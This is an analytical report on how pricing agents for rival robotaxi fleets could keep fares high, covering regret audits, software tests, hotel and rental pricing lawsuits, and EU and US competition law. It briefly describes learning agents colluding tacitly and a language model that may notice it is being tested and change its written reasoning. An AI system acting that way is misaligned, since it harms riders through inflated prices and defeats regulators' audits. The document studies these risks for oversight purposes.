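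The paper includes a two-seller market that translates easily into fares for two taxi fleets. In this version, there are 100 potential riders, and each values a ride with either fleet at somewhere from $0 to $50. Every amount is equally likely, and a rider's value for one fleet is unrelated to their value for the other. Each rider picks the better deal, or stays home if neither ride is worth the fare. One fleet has a cost of $5 a ride, and its rival charges $33. The first fleet can charge one of three fares.

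| Fare | Rides | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 64 | $642 |
| $25 | 44 | $884 |
| $33 | 28 | $790 |

If the fleet always charges $33, it has a regret of $94 per 100 potential riders, because it would have earned that much more by undercutting the other fleet at $25. Both fleets still benefit from the high fares.

Comparing a fleet's profit with what the best single fare would earn is too weak a test. Suppose the fleet can tell which riders value both services at less than $25. It charges them $15 and earns $100, and charges everyone else $33 and earns $790. The total of $890 is more than any single fare in the table earns, so by this measure the fleet has no regret. Yet when it charged $33, it would have earned more on average by charging $25.

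The audit therefore uses calibrated regret, also known as swap regret. For each fare the fleet used, the auditor finds the one replacement that would have added most to its profit on those occasions, then adds up the gains:

calibrated regret = sum over fares used of (profit with the best replacement − actual profit) ÷ number of rounds.

A round is one occasion on which the fleet sets a fare. In the example, replacing the $33 fare with $25 adds $94, and replacing the $15 fare with any other doesn't help, so the fleet's calibrated regret is again $94 per 100 potential riders.

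This deals with the concert quite well. Both fleets can charge far more when the crowd comes out and still pass, as long as each fare was about the best one for the occasions on which the fleet used it. Scarcity needn't cause trouble either if the auditor counts rides given rather than requests received. A fleet with no free cars could not have given more rides at a lower fare, so it has no regret.

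A company might object that undercutting its rival would have started a price war. The audit deliberately makes no allowance for this, since it takes the rival's fares as given. Hartline and colleagues regard software that accounts for such reactions as a problem in itself, because it can sustain tacit collusion. Taking those fares as given also means that an auditor doesn't have to settle why Q-learning agents keep prices high. Their pricing shows regret whether they threaten each other or fail to notice a profitable cut.

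### The data and the costs

The auditor can't see how many people would have ridden at fares the fleet didn't charge, so the software has to try them. In each round it assigns a probability to every fare, draws one at random using those probabilities, and logs the probabilities, the fare and the number of rides that followed. If it charges $25 in 5 percent of rounds, the auditor counts each ride at $25 twenty times, which gives the right average for that fare over many rounds. The auditor can do this without the source code or the rival's data.

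Economists have used a related test on procurement auctions, where all the firms' bids show what a lower bid would have won. A ride app leaves no such record, so the audit depends on experiments.

The regulator also chooses a target level of regret. The auditor adds a margin for error to the estimate, and the fleet passes if the total is no more than twice the target. With enough data, a fleet whose regret is at or below the target will very probably pass, and one at twice the target or more will very probably fail. The number of rounds that guarantees this is

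2 × ln(2n² ÷ error rate) × (n × highest fare ÷ target)² × (1 ÷ q + 1)²,

where n is the number of possible fares and q is the lowest probability with which the software tries any of them. For the three fares above, take an error rate of 5 percent, a q of 5 percent and a target of 47 cents per potential rider, half of the fleet's actual regret. The formula gives about 230 million rounds. A fleet that set one fare every three minutes would need more than 1,300 years. If it drew a new fare for each of a million quotes a day, it would need about eight months, and neighbors would see different fares at random. The formula covers the worst case, so less data may do in practice, but an audit of one concert night is out of the question.

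*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) no longer requires sellers to try every price. For an untested fare, the auditor assumes the fleet would have sold as many rides as it did at the next lower fare it tried. If our fleet tried only $15 and $33, the auditor would assume 64 rides at $25 instead of 44, and estimate a regret of $494. If the fleet had never charged less than $33, the auditor would assume all 100 people would have ridden at $25. A company that avoids experimenting with fares can therefore fail the audit even if it is competing, because the burden of proof is on the seller.

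The harder problem is that an auditor who doesn't know a seller's cost uses whichever plausible figure makes the regret smallest. In the example, the regret disappears if a ride costs $11 instead of $5, because $33 is then the best of the three fares. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found that assuming a higher cost can also reduce the estimated regret of learning agents. They ran two Q-learning sellers in the same market for a million rounds. The sellers' prices, converted to the fares used here, mostly ended at $30 and $32.50, above the competitive $25 and $27.50. The first seller's estimated regret was about 60 cents per potential rider at its true cost of $5, but about 15 cents at an assumed cost of $15. With a pass mark of 30 cents, the seller would pass if the auditor considered $15 plausible.

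A robotaxi company could argue for such a figure in good faith. A car that takes a $33 trip to the suburbs can't pick up anyone downtown for the next 40 minutes, and the profit it misses there is part of the ride's cost. That missed profit is small at 3 p.m. and large when a concert ends, but the audit assumes one fixed cost. If the auditor accepts a range wide enough for the concert, a fleet could keep its fares high all afternoon and still pass. An auditor would have to set the range hour by hour using data on idle cars.

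### A rival that doesn't respond

The main objection to regret audits is that a fleet can have no regret and still charge high fares. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers. One uses software that guarantees almost no regret in the long run. The other ignores its rival and draws its prices at random from a fixed probability distribution.

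Suppose two fleets compete for riders who will pay up to $40, always take the cheaper car, and cost nothing to serve. One fleet is unresponsive and picks a fare at random between $0 and $40 each time. The other learns that its best fare is $20, which wins half of the riders and earns $10 per potential rider. The unresponsive fleet wins the other half at an average fare of $10, earning $5 per potential rider. Riders pay $15 on average, although real competition would push fares close to zero.

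Fares go much higher if the unresponsive fleet chooses its probabilities better. It could charge $40 on 37 percent of occasions and otherwise vary its fare between about $15 and $40, so that its chance of charging more than any given fare in that range is $14.70 divided by that fare. The learning fleet then earns about $14.70 per potential rider whether it charges $20, $30 or just under $40. A tiny adjustment to the probabilities makes just under $40 the learning fleet's most profitable fare. The unresponsive fleet also earns about $14.70 per potential rider, by randomly undercutting that fare, and riders pay $29.40 on average.

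That is 74 percent of the monopoly fare, the same share that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically. Neither fleet threatens the other or would gain noticeably by switching to different software. The unresponsive fleet couldn't make a threat, because it never reacts to anything. Their model assumes that riders never take the bus instead, so the 74 percent may not carry over to a real city, but fares there could still be high without any threats between fleets.

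The auditors reply that the unresponsive fleet would fail the audit. In the simpler example, it earns $5 per potential rider but could have earned almost $20 by always charging slightly less than its rival. Hartline, Wang and Zhang point out that two sellers can't keep their prices above the competitive level if both have vanishing calibrated regret, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree. The weaker test, which compares a seller's earnings with those from the best single price, doesn't rule out high prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang give an example in which both sellers pass it and both charge too much.

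Researchers still disagree about what to call the unresponsive seller. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Jason Hartline says that "collusion is a two-way thing" and that any seller must be able to avoid it by its own choices. He would ban pricing software that has swap regret. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, replies that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb", which has not been illegal. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) accepts that an auditor can't distinguish a seller who sets a high price to get others to raise theirs from one who doesn't know any better, but he counts neither as competitive.

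The auditors' reply is sound as long as the audit covers every company in the market. A city that tested only the fleets with learning software would pass the learner in this example and not examine the fleet causing the problem. A city that tested every company would also fail those with clumsy fare formulas or fares set by hand, so a failed audit is good evidence that fares weren't competitive, but not that anyone colluded.

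### Tests on the software itself

An investigator with access to the software can test how it would respond to fares that never occurred. Reading the source code helps little with this. Hartline notes that the code of agents that learned to keep prices high would show no intent to collude, because it describes only how they learn.

Since the October 2026 audit of Q-learning agents, the usual test of forcing one agent to cut its price is no longer enough to show that its rival punishes price cuts. The investigator should also force a fare increase, run the same test on random policies, and calculate the best sequence of fares against the frozen rival, as the audit did. A real threat of punishment would have made changing policy unprofitable, but in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested, at least one agent could have earned more by doing so.

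Re-pairing is the most useful test for separating coordination from scarcity. The investigator simulates the same concert with the same riders and cars, but replaces one fleet's agent with one from a separate training run. If fares fall by half, a shortage of cars can't have kept them high. Some of the fall could be an ordinary response to a cheaper rival, so the investigator should also work out the most profitable fare against the new rival. If fares stay high, that doesn't prove scarcity, because some agents learn to charge a high price whatever their rival does.

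For fleets too complicated to solve exactly, the investigator could use the retraining test suggested earlier for the simulated robotaxi fleets. If the new agent earns no more than the old one, that proves little, because the new agent may have trained badly.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes a test that needs no information about demand or costs. In a market with 15 prices, the investigator records what both frozen policies would charge after each of the 225 possible pairs of last-period prices, and draws an arrow from each pair to the one that follows. Every path eventually reaches a pair that repeats or a cycle of pairs. In a simple competitive market, most pairs lead straight there. If the agents punish price cuts, many paths first pass through the same low-price pair, which forms a bottleneck.

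Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents, the size of the largest bottleneck correlated with the collusion index at 0.67. This helps in deciding where to look but leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The correlation is also with high profits, not with threats, and the October 2026 audit found that prices can detour through low levels for other reasons. Eschenbaum and Meylahn don't treat a bottleneck as proof of collusion, and note that it might reflect an operational constraint. The method can also miss agents that would respond to a price cut by competing forever, because their high price then becomes a small, separate part of the diagram.

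Robotaxi software would be much harder to map. With 100 possible fares, two fleets and a memory of two periods, it could face 100 million situations, before counting where any car is. The software may keep learning after the test or choose its fares partly at random. The investigator also has to know that the tested version is the one setting fares. Hartline, Long and Zhang cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that a company can hide bad behavior from a test.

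*Faithful yet Collusive* argues that reading a language model's written reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion, and suggests also presenting the model with hypothetical moves by its competitors. But the model may recognize that it is being tested, and could then change its reasoning.

### What regulators can see now

New York City's taxi regulator publishes records of completed Uber and Lyft trips, including when the rider requested the car, when the trip began and ended, the zones, the fare and the driver's pay. These records are very useful for price screens and for measuring waits. They leave out everyone who saw the fare and closed the app, so they can't show directly how many more people would have ridden for $5 less.

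Driverless operators in California report their trips and mileage, including miles without a passenger, to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Empty miles are a poor measure of spare cars because a busy fleet adds them on the way to each pick-up, while a car parked all evening adds none. Monthly totals also can't show how many cars were free near an arena at 11 p.m.

To investigate whether fleets are coordinating fares, an overseer would need the number of free, busy and out-of-service cars in each zone every few minutes. It would also need the fares that riders saw and declined, the requests that the fleets refused, and a reasonable estimate of running costs. A regret audit would also require the probabilities with which the software chose each fare. Testing the software would require a working copy and a simulator that could run both fleets' agents, which rival companies may be reluctant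 to share.

To judge intent, an overseer needs different records: the reward each agent trained on, any written instructions, and the companies' contracts and messages. A reward that included a rival's profit would be strong evidence of a plan, but one based only on the fleet's own profit would not clear a company, because agents with that reward have learned to charge high prices in most of the experiments.

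### Matching the method to the form of coordination

The table below gives a judgment of what each method could catch with good data, assuming the auditor knows the fleets' costs fairly well and applies the regret audit to every fleet.

| What keeps fares high | Price screens | Capacity tests | Regret audits | Software tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers agree on fares | Perhaps, if fares change suddenly | Show idle cars, not the agreement | Fail the fleets | Only if the agreement is in the code or reward |
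| Agents punish price cuts | Rarely | Show idle cars, not the threat | Fail the fleets | Yes |
| Agents never try a profitable cut | Rarely | Show idle cars, not the error | Fail the fleets | Yes |
| One supplier maximizes several fleets' joint profit | Perhaps, by comparing its clients with other fleets | Show idle cars, not the common aim | Fail the fleets | Yes, from the reward |
| One fleet ignores its rival and the other learns | Rarely | May show idle cars | Fail the unresponsive fleet | Yes |
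| Companies keep their fleets small | Rarely | Only with data on the cost of cars | Pass the fleets | No, if people decide how many cars to buy |

For the concert, an overseer could sensibly start by counting the idle cars, since a real shortage would explain the surge without further investigation of the fares. If many cars were free, a regret audit over a longer period could show whether each fleet was competing, and tests on the software could show whether the agents' reactions to each other affected the fares. Companies that deliberately kept their fleets small would be the hardest to catch. Their cars would be full and a lower fare would earn them nothing extra, so their pricing software could pass every test even though managers had caused the shortage by limiting how many cars they bought.

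## When competition law applies to fares set by learning agents

Suppose an overseer has shown that both fleets had plenty of free cars after the concert, and that their agents' reactions to each other kept the fare at $30. That usually would not prove that either company broke competition law. American and European law mainly prohibit companies from arranging high prices together, and two companies whose agents learned separately may never have arranged anything.

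### Agreements and concerted practices

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts read these words together as requiring an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel-pricing software, the Third Circuit appeals court repeated the standard definitions of an agreement, which include a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Companies can agree without writing anything down, as long as each commits to the plan on the understanding that the others are doing the same.

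Agreements between competitors on prices are illegal per se, meaning they break the law even if the prices are reasonable. So are plain agreements to hold back supply. If two robotaxi companies agreed to buy 120 cars each instead of 160, they could not defend themselves by showing that they never discussed fares. For most other agreements, judges use the rule of reason and weigh the harm to competition against any benefits.

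Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, along with a looser category called concerted practices. In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the European Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. If one robotaxi company emailed another its planned fares for next month, that could be a concerted practice even if the other promised nothing in return. But there has to be some direct or indirect contact. The court has also said that companies may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do or are likely to do.

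Parallel pricing without contact is therefore generally lawful. If one fleet raises its fare from $20 to $22 and the other sees this in the app and follows, each may simply have decided what was best for itself. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, a Ninth Circuit decision on hotel software, Judge Bea (2025) confirms that this holds even when companies deliberately follow one another. One reason, which Stephen Breyer pointed out in 1988 when he was an appeals court judge, is that it would be hard to order a company to set its prices without regard to how its rivals will react.

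Plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of a cartel, so American courts let them prove an agreement indirectly, by showing parallel conduct together with "plus factors." The Third Circuit lists three: a motive to fix prices, conduct against the company's own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. In a market with only a few sellers, the first two are weak evidence, because any company there has a motive to keep prices up and a reason not to start a price war. A failed regret audit would also be weak evidence, because a court could attribute the missed fare cut to ordinary caution about a rival's response.

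### Does learned coordination escape the law?

The law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke argued in their 2016 book *Virtual Competition* that pricing software could open a gap in these rules. Applied to robotaxis, the argument goes like this:

1. Section 1 and Article 101 apply only if companies have made an agreement or had some contact, however high their prices are.
2. Pricing agents can learn to keep fares above the competitive level without any contact between their companies.
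3. One agent's reactions to another's fares are neither an agreement nor contact.
4. So companies whose agents keep fares high in this way have not broken either law.

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement between companies. However, in 1984 an appeals court overturned the commission's order against makers of a gasoline additive, and said that without an agreement the commission needed evidence such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any legitimate business reason. A pricing rule that served only to punish fare cuts might meet that test, but an agent that only learned from its own profits probably would not. In the EU, Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which several companies can hold collectively. In principle, that could cover two robotaxi companies that coordinated tacitly and charged excessive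 fares, though such a case would be unusual.

Sceptics dispute the second premise. The economist Ulrich Schwalbe argued in 2018 that coordination between algorithms is harder to achieve than many lawyers assume, and that its success in simple simulations is weak evidence about real markets. Slow learning in Calvano and colleagues' experiment supports this view, as does the finding that many agents failed to coordinate with partners they had not trained with. But language models in Fish and colleagues' study reached high prices within 300 periods, and German fuel margins rose after competing stations adopted pricing software. The premise is therefore true of some simulated markets and plausible for some real ones, but nobody has shown that it holds for robotaxis.

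The third premise is the most disputed in law. In 1969, before he became a judge, Richard Posner argued that a company makes an offer when it raises its price expecting rivals to follow, and that rivals accept the offer by following. On that view, section 1 could cover tacit collusion. Courts did not adopt the idea, and in 2015 Posner himself wrote an appeals court opinion that accepted tacit collusion as lawful.

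Competitors can communicate through prices. In 1992 the Justice Department sued several airlines that had posted fares with future start and end dates in a shared database, alleging that they were using these fares to negotiate increases. The airlines settled. Two pricing agents could conceivably learn to signal in a similar way, for example by posting fares at 4 a.m. that no rider would pay. It would be difficult to connect those signals to a person.

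Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, addressed that difficulty in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, saying that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the ...". This works well if managers knowingly put confidential data into a shared tool. It's less helpful if two companies each trained an agent on its own profits and neither knew what the agents had learned. Even a manager who keeps using an agent after learning that it punishes fare cuts has not reached an understanding with the rival company. The gap that Ezrachi and Stucke described therefore seems real, although it covers only companies that have acted entirely independently.

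### Harrington's proposal

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed closing the gap by making it illegal per se to use a pricing algorithm with collusive properties, such as one that rewards a rival for keeping its price high and punishes it for cutting. He argued that courts look for communication between managers because they can't observe the strategies in managers' heads. An investigator can test software, however, by feeding it a rival's prices and recording what it does. The ban would partly answer Breyer's objection, because a court could order a company to remove a specific rule.

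Someone would first have to decide which properties of pricing agents to prohibit. Harrington suggested training agents in simulated markets, comparing those that reached high prices with those that competed, and then testing whether banning the distinguishing features would lower prices. This may be difficult because some pricing rules can both help and harm riders. A fleet that immediately matches its rival's fare cuts gives riders a lower fare that day, but it also gives the rival less reason to cut fares in the first place.

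Harrington's ban would cover agents that have learned to punish price cuts. It might miss agents that never found a profitable cut, which is how Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain the high prices in Calvano and colleagues' market. The regret standard that Hartline and colleagues propose would cover both, along with companies that simply price badly. Neither proposal is law in the United States or the EU.

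### Two lawsuits over the same hotel software

American courts have mostly dealt with a different problem, in which competitors buy their pricing from the same supplier. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy if the competitors also agree with one another. The supplier is the hub, its contracts with the competitors are the spokes, and the competitors' agreement is the rim. Without a rim, there are only separate contracts with one supplier, which are much harder to challenge.

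Two of the leading cases concern Cendyn, whose software recommends hotel room rates. In *Gibson*, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip claimed that the hotels' licenses for the software had together raised prices. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another, and they didn't allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to set another's rates. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case in August 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in April 2026.

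Bea compares Cendyn to a market research firm that many hotels might hire. If the firm told them all that guests like to sleep late, they might all start charging for late check-out, but they would have as much incentive to compete as before. The opinion leaves open whether the answer would change if the supplier shared confidential data among its clients, and whether a company restrains trade by giving a supplier binding power over its prices. Both questions could matter for robotaxis, the second because nobody can review every fare that an agent sets for a busy fleet the way a hotel manager can review a recommended rate.

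The American Antitrust Institute asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision. It objected that the decision exempts shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny even though experts agree that such software can raise prices (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*).

In July 2026 the Third Circuit allowed a similar lawsuit against casino hotels in Atlantic City to go ahead. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) reports that it was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of price-fixing by algorithm survive a motion to dismiss. These guests did allege pooling. They claimed that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private prices and occupancy, knew that its competitors were doing the same, and accepted the resulting recommendations 90 percent of the time. The software allegedly let hotels override its recommendations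 only in "extreme circumstances" and scored them on how often they did so. A former Cendyn executive had also encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the decision doesn't establish that Cendyn pooled anything. The Las Vegas guests and the Atlantic City guests gave quite different descriptions of Cendyn's products, and no court has yet decided which is accurate.

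Some of the evidence may also be weaker than it looks. The guests allege that the Atlantic City hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25 percent more for them. Consumer prices rose by about 14 percent over those years, which accounts for more than half of the increase. The judges were struck that casino hotels had let rooms stand empty when every extra guest might gamble, and wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. But software that maximized profit from rooms alone, with no data on gambling, would also set rates too high for a casino. That wouldn't require any agreement, though it wouldn't explain why managers kept accepting the recommendations.

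The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a claim can survive if competitors gave the supplier sensitive, non-public data and the supplier pooled that data to make its recommendations. Without pooling, courts will probably dismiss the claim that competitors agreed with each other.

The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts in California and Arizona, where Waymo serves San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Neither decision binds federal courts in Austin or Atlanta, which are in other circuits.

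### RealPage and the Justice Department's advice

The rental software company RealPage has faced claims from the federal government, several states and private tenants. The federal case led in November 2025 to a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. According to Glad's summary, RealPage can keep selling pricing software, but it may use only rental data that is at least 12 months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor.

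Similar terms would be much more restrictive for robotaxis. Landlords can still use last year's rents to help set this year's, but a year-old count of idle cars near an arena is almost useless for setting tonight's fare. A supplier that had to wait 12 months before using one fleet's data to price another's would have little reason to pool the data.

The other cases have continued. The Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reports that a court refused to throw out the states' case around the start of October. One landlord, LivCor, had already agreed to pay $7 million and stop using other landlords' non-public data. In the private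 litigation, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). A judge has canceled the March 2027 jury trial date in the District of Columbia's separate case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

Even large settlements like these don't decide what the law is, and companies may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The RealPage cases are therefore better evidence of what enforcers object to than of what a court would prohibit.

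New York went further and banned building owners from using such software to set rents. A federal judge has blocked that law for now, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that it restricts free speech (Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). A fare that software charges automatically looks less like speech than a recommendation to a landlord does, so a ban on shared robotaxi pricing might be easier to defend.

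In September 2026, Glad advised companies to "know what data go in, where the outputs go" and whether a tool pools competitors' private information, according to Morrison Foerster. A robotaxi company can fairly safely use the fares in a rival's public app, but not data on the rival's idle cars, planned fares or refused requests, unless the rival has published them. The company would also need to know whether its supplier uses the company's data to set anyone else's fares.

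Glad raised a less obvious risk in May. Many AI providers train their models on what users type in, so two fleets that gave the same language model their private capacity data could be sharing it with each other. If both fleets understood this, the model could become the hub of a conspiracy.

Prosecutors could in theory bring criminal charges over such arrangements, but A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that courts have not tested this. In the best-known criminal case involving pricing algorithms, from 2015, an online poster seller pleaded guilty to agreeing on prices with competitors and using software to carry out the agreement. The agreement was between people, so the software raised no new legal question.

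In November 2026, ticket buyers sued several large US airlines, alleging that they shared private dynamic-pricing information through a common data hub, as Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange* reports. If the case leads to a ruling, it could be a closer guide to robotaxis than the rental cases, because air fares, like robotaxi fares, change quickly and depend on limited capacity.

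### California's law and European guidance

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, directly addresses shared pricing software. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* notes that commercial terms include service levels, availability and output, so the definition could cover software that decides how many robotaxis to send out.

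The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 16729* (2026) prohibits using or distributing such software only as part of a conspiracy that already violates state antitrust law, or when someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price or term. Lawmakers dropped an earlier draft's ban on algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

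AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. A plaintiff must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but not facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could matter a lot for robotaxis, because the companies hold the reward, the training records and the supplier's contracts, and a plaintiff who gets past the first stage can demand them. The law changes little for two fleets with separate software, because they don't share an algorithm in the ordinary sense and would still be liable only if they had conspired.

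The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat pricing software as under the control of the company that uses it, so a company can't escape liability by blaming its algorithm. The guidelines also warn that competitors may exchange sensitive information through a shared pricing tool.

The European Court of Justice had already considered a shared system in *Eturas*, a 2016 case about a Lithuanian travel-booking website. The site's operator sent travel agencies a message saying it would cap their online discounts at 3 percent. The court ruled that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice, even if they had not spoken to each other. An agency could avoid that presumption by distancing itself from the practice, for example by objecting to the message or reporting it.

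MLex reports that a Commission official named McCallum described a large-scale exercise on pricing algorithms that had turned up "red flags". McCallum also pointed out that EU enforcers don't need to prove an agreement. They still need evidence of contact, so a concerted practice is easier to prove than an agreement when fleets share a supplier, but not much easier when the fleets have no connection.

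### Uber, Ola and Webtaxi

Three authorities have considered whether a ride-hailing app fixes prices when it sets one fare for many independent drivers, and they reached different answers.

In *Meyer v. Kalanick*, Uber rider Spencer Meyer sued Travis Kalanick, then the company's chief executive. Meyer argued that drivers had agreed not to compete on price by accepting the fares that Uber's algorithm set. Judge Jed Rakoff let the case proceed in 2016, reasoning that each driver had more to gain from accepting the common fare if the others accepted it too, which made an agreement among them plausible. But an appeals court ruled in 2017 that Meyer could be bound by the arbitration clause in Uber's terms, and the case went to an arbitrator, who found for Uber in 2020. Rakoff then refused to set that result aside. No court decided after a trial whether Uber's fares were illegal.

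India's competition authority rejected a similar complaint against Uber and its rival Ola in 2018. It found no evidence that drivers had agreed with each other to let the platforms coordinate their prices. India's Supreme Court left that conclusion in place in 2020.

Luxembourg's competition council found in 2018 that Webtaxi, a taxi booking platform, was fixing prices. The platform's algorithm set a fare that drivers and passengers could not negotiate. But the council exempted the arrangement because it reduced empty driving and waiting times, passengers shared in the benefits, and enough competition remained outside the platform. EU law allows the same kind of exemption, but the companies must prove that the benefits require the restriction.

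A robotaxi company that owns its cars sets its fares alone, so section 1, which requires at least two parties, does not apply to them. Replacing drivers therefore removes a possible legal limit on fares as well as the labor-side constraint, though Meyer's experience suggests that the legal limit was never strong. If different companies or private owners supply the cars, it is again an open question whether section 1 applies.

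### Six ways to price a robotaxi

The table gives a judgment of how the law would treat six arrangements in late 2026, and the last column shows how certain each judgment is. None of the decisions above concerned robotaxis.

| Arrangement | United States | European Union | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival fleets with separately trained agents | Lawful without an agreement | Lawful without contact | High in the US, fairly high in the EU |
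| One supplier pools rival fleets' private data | Probably illegal if the fleets knew and usually followed its fares | Probably illegal | Moderate in the US, fairly high in the EU |
| One supplier serves rival fleets without pooling | Probably lawful | Probably lawful without contact or a shared understanding | Moderate |
| One booking app prices rival fleets | Depends on who sells the ride | Risky unless exempt | Low |
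| One network prices privately owned robotaxis | Probably lawful | Possibly exempt | Low |
| One dominant fleet charges high fares | Lawful | Illegal only in extreme cases | High in the US, moderate in the EU |

If Waymo and Zoox each trained its own agent and the agents learned to keep fares high, neither company would have made an agreement, though this is slightly less certain in the EU because the idea of a concerted practice is more flexible. A small amount of contact between the companies could change that conclusion. For example, an executive might announce that the company will hold its fares as long as its rival does, or engineers from the two companies might test their agents against each other in a shared simulator. A regulator could find such a test useful, but companies that ran it on their own would be giving each other detailed information about future fares.

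A supplier that pools data is the riskiest of the six arrangements. On the night of the concert, it would know that both fleets had 40 percent of their capacity idle, and could recommend $30 to each. A company with its own software would know only about its own idle cars and might cut its fare to fill them. If both companies understood that the supplier worked this way and nearly always charged the fares it recommended, the case would look much like the one the Third Circuit allowed to proceed. Winning would be harder than bringing the case, because the plaintiffs would have to prove both the pooling and the understanding. A company that didn't know its data were going to a rival would have a much better defense.

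*Gibson* suggests that, without pooling, fleets can buy the same software if each decides to independently, even though agents with the same design may coordinate more easily, as Eschenbaum and colleagues found in some versions of their market. The supplier's sales pitch could change the answer. US agencies have argued that competitors can enter an agreement by accepting an invitation to act together, for instance by signing up with a common supplier (Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025)). A supplier that promised an end to fare wars once every fleet in the city had joined would come close to making such an invitation. The contract also matters, because Bea did not decide whether a company may give a supplier binding control of its prices.

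When a booking app such as Uber's sets fares for several fleets, a court would probably look first at who is selling the ride. If Uber negotiates a price with each fleet separately, buys the rides and resells them to the public, it's a retailer choosing its own prices, and the fleets can still compete over what they charge Uber. If the fleets are the sellers and Uber only sets their fares, the arrangement resembles *Meyer*, but with a few large companies instead of thousands of drivers. An agreement among a few companies is easier to reach and could do more harm, because each of them could otherwise compete with its own app.

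Uber would argue, as Webtaxi might have, that a single app reduces empty driving and waiting. That is a good reason for common dispatch but a weaker one for common fares. Rosaia estimated that riders in New York would be better off if the platforms shared idle drivers but kept setting their own fares. An app could likewise show each fleet's own fare next to its waiting time. In California, an app that forced fleets to accept its fares might also violate AB 325's rule on coercion, although it's unclear whether a standard contract term counts as coercion.

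Private owners who lend their cars to a network, as Elon Musk has proposed for Tesla, are closer to Uber's drivers. If the network rents the cars and sells the rides, its fares are probably its own. If each owner is the seller, a plaintiff could repeat Meyer's argument. The network would have a better defense than an app that serves large rival fleets, because a rider who needs a car in five minutes can't bargain with hundreds of owners. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar point about music in 1979, when it declined to treat a joint license for thousands of composers' songs as illegal per se. But owners could still compete if the network let them set their own fares, so a court that applied the rule of reason might ask why the network sets fares for them.

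A single dominant fleet could legally charge the full monopoly fare in the United States. Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolization, which requires both monopoly power and conduct that improperly gains or protects it. Charging a high price isn't such conduct, but paying every booking app to exclude rival fleets could be. Temporary fares below cost could also qualify, but only if the company had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses later. Waymo's plan to take its cars off Uber's app would normally be lawful, since even a monopolist can usually choose its business partners.

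The plaintiff would also have to prove monopoly power. Waymo has about 15 percent of ride bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so it is far from a monopoly if the market includes Uber and Lyft. It would be much closer to one in a market for driverless rides alone. A court would have to decide whether enough riders would switch to a human driver if driverless fares rose.

In the EU, Article 102 prohibits a dominant company from charging unfair prices. Under a test from a 1978 case about bananas, an authority compares the price with the cost and asks whether the price is unfair in itself or compared with competing products. Authorities have rarely used this power, and most of the recent cases concern medicines. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), published in September, deal with conduct that excludes competitors, not with high prices as such.

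An authority that targeted the highest fares could easily pick the wrong hours. In the earlier example of a monopolist with 300 cars, market power raised the off-peak fare but not the higher peak fare. The authority would have its strongest case against a fare that stayed far above cost, including the cost of the cars, when much of the fleet was idle.

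## Rules on fares and entry that need no proof of agreement

On the night of the concert, riders paid $30 while 40 percent of the fleets' capacity went unused. They would have paid the same if the companies had secretly fixed the fare, if their agents had learned to keep it high, or if one company had owned all the cars. Of these, American competition law clearly forbids only the secret agreement. A city that wants lower fares may therefore prefer rules that apply whatever the cause of the high fare.

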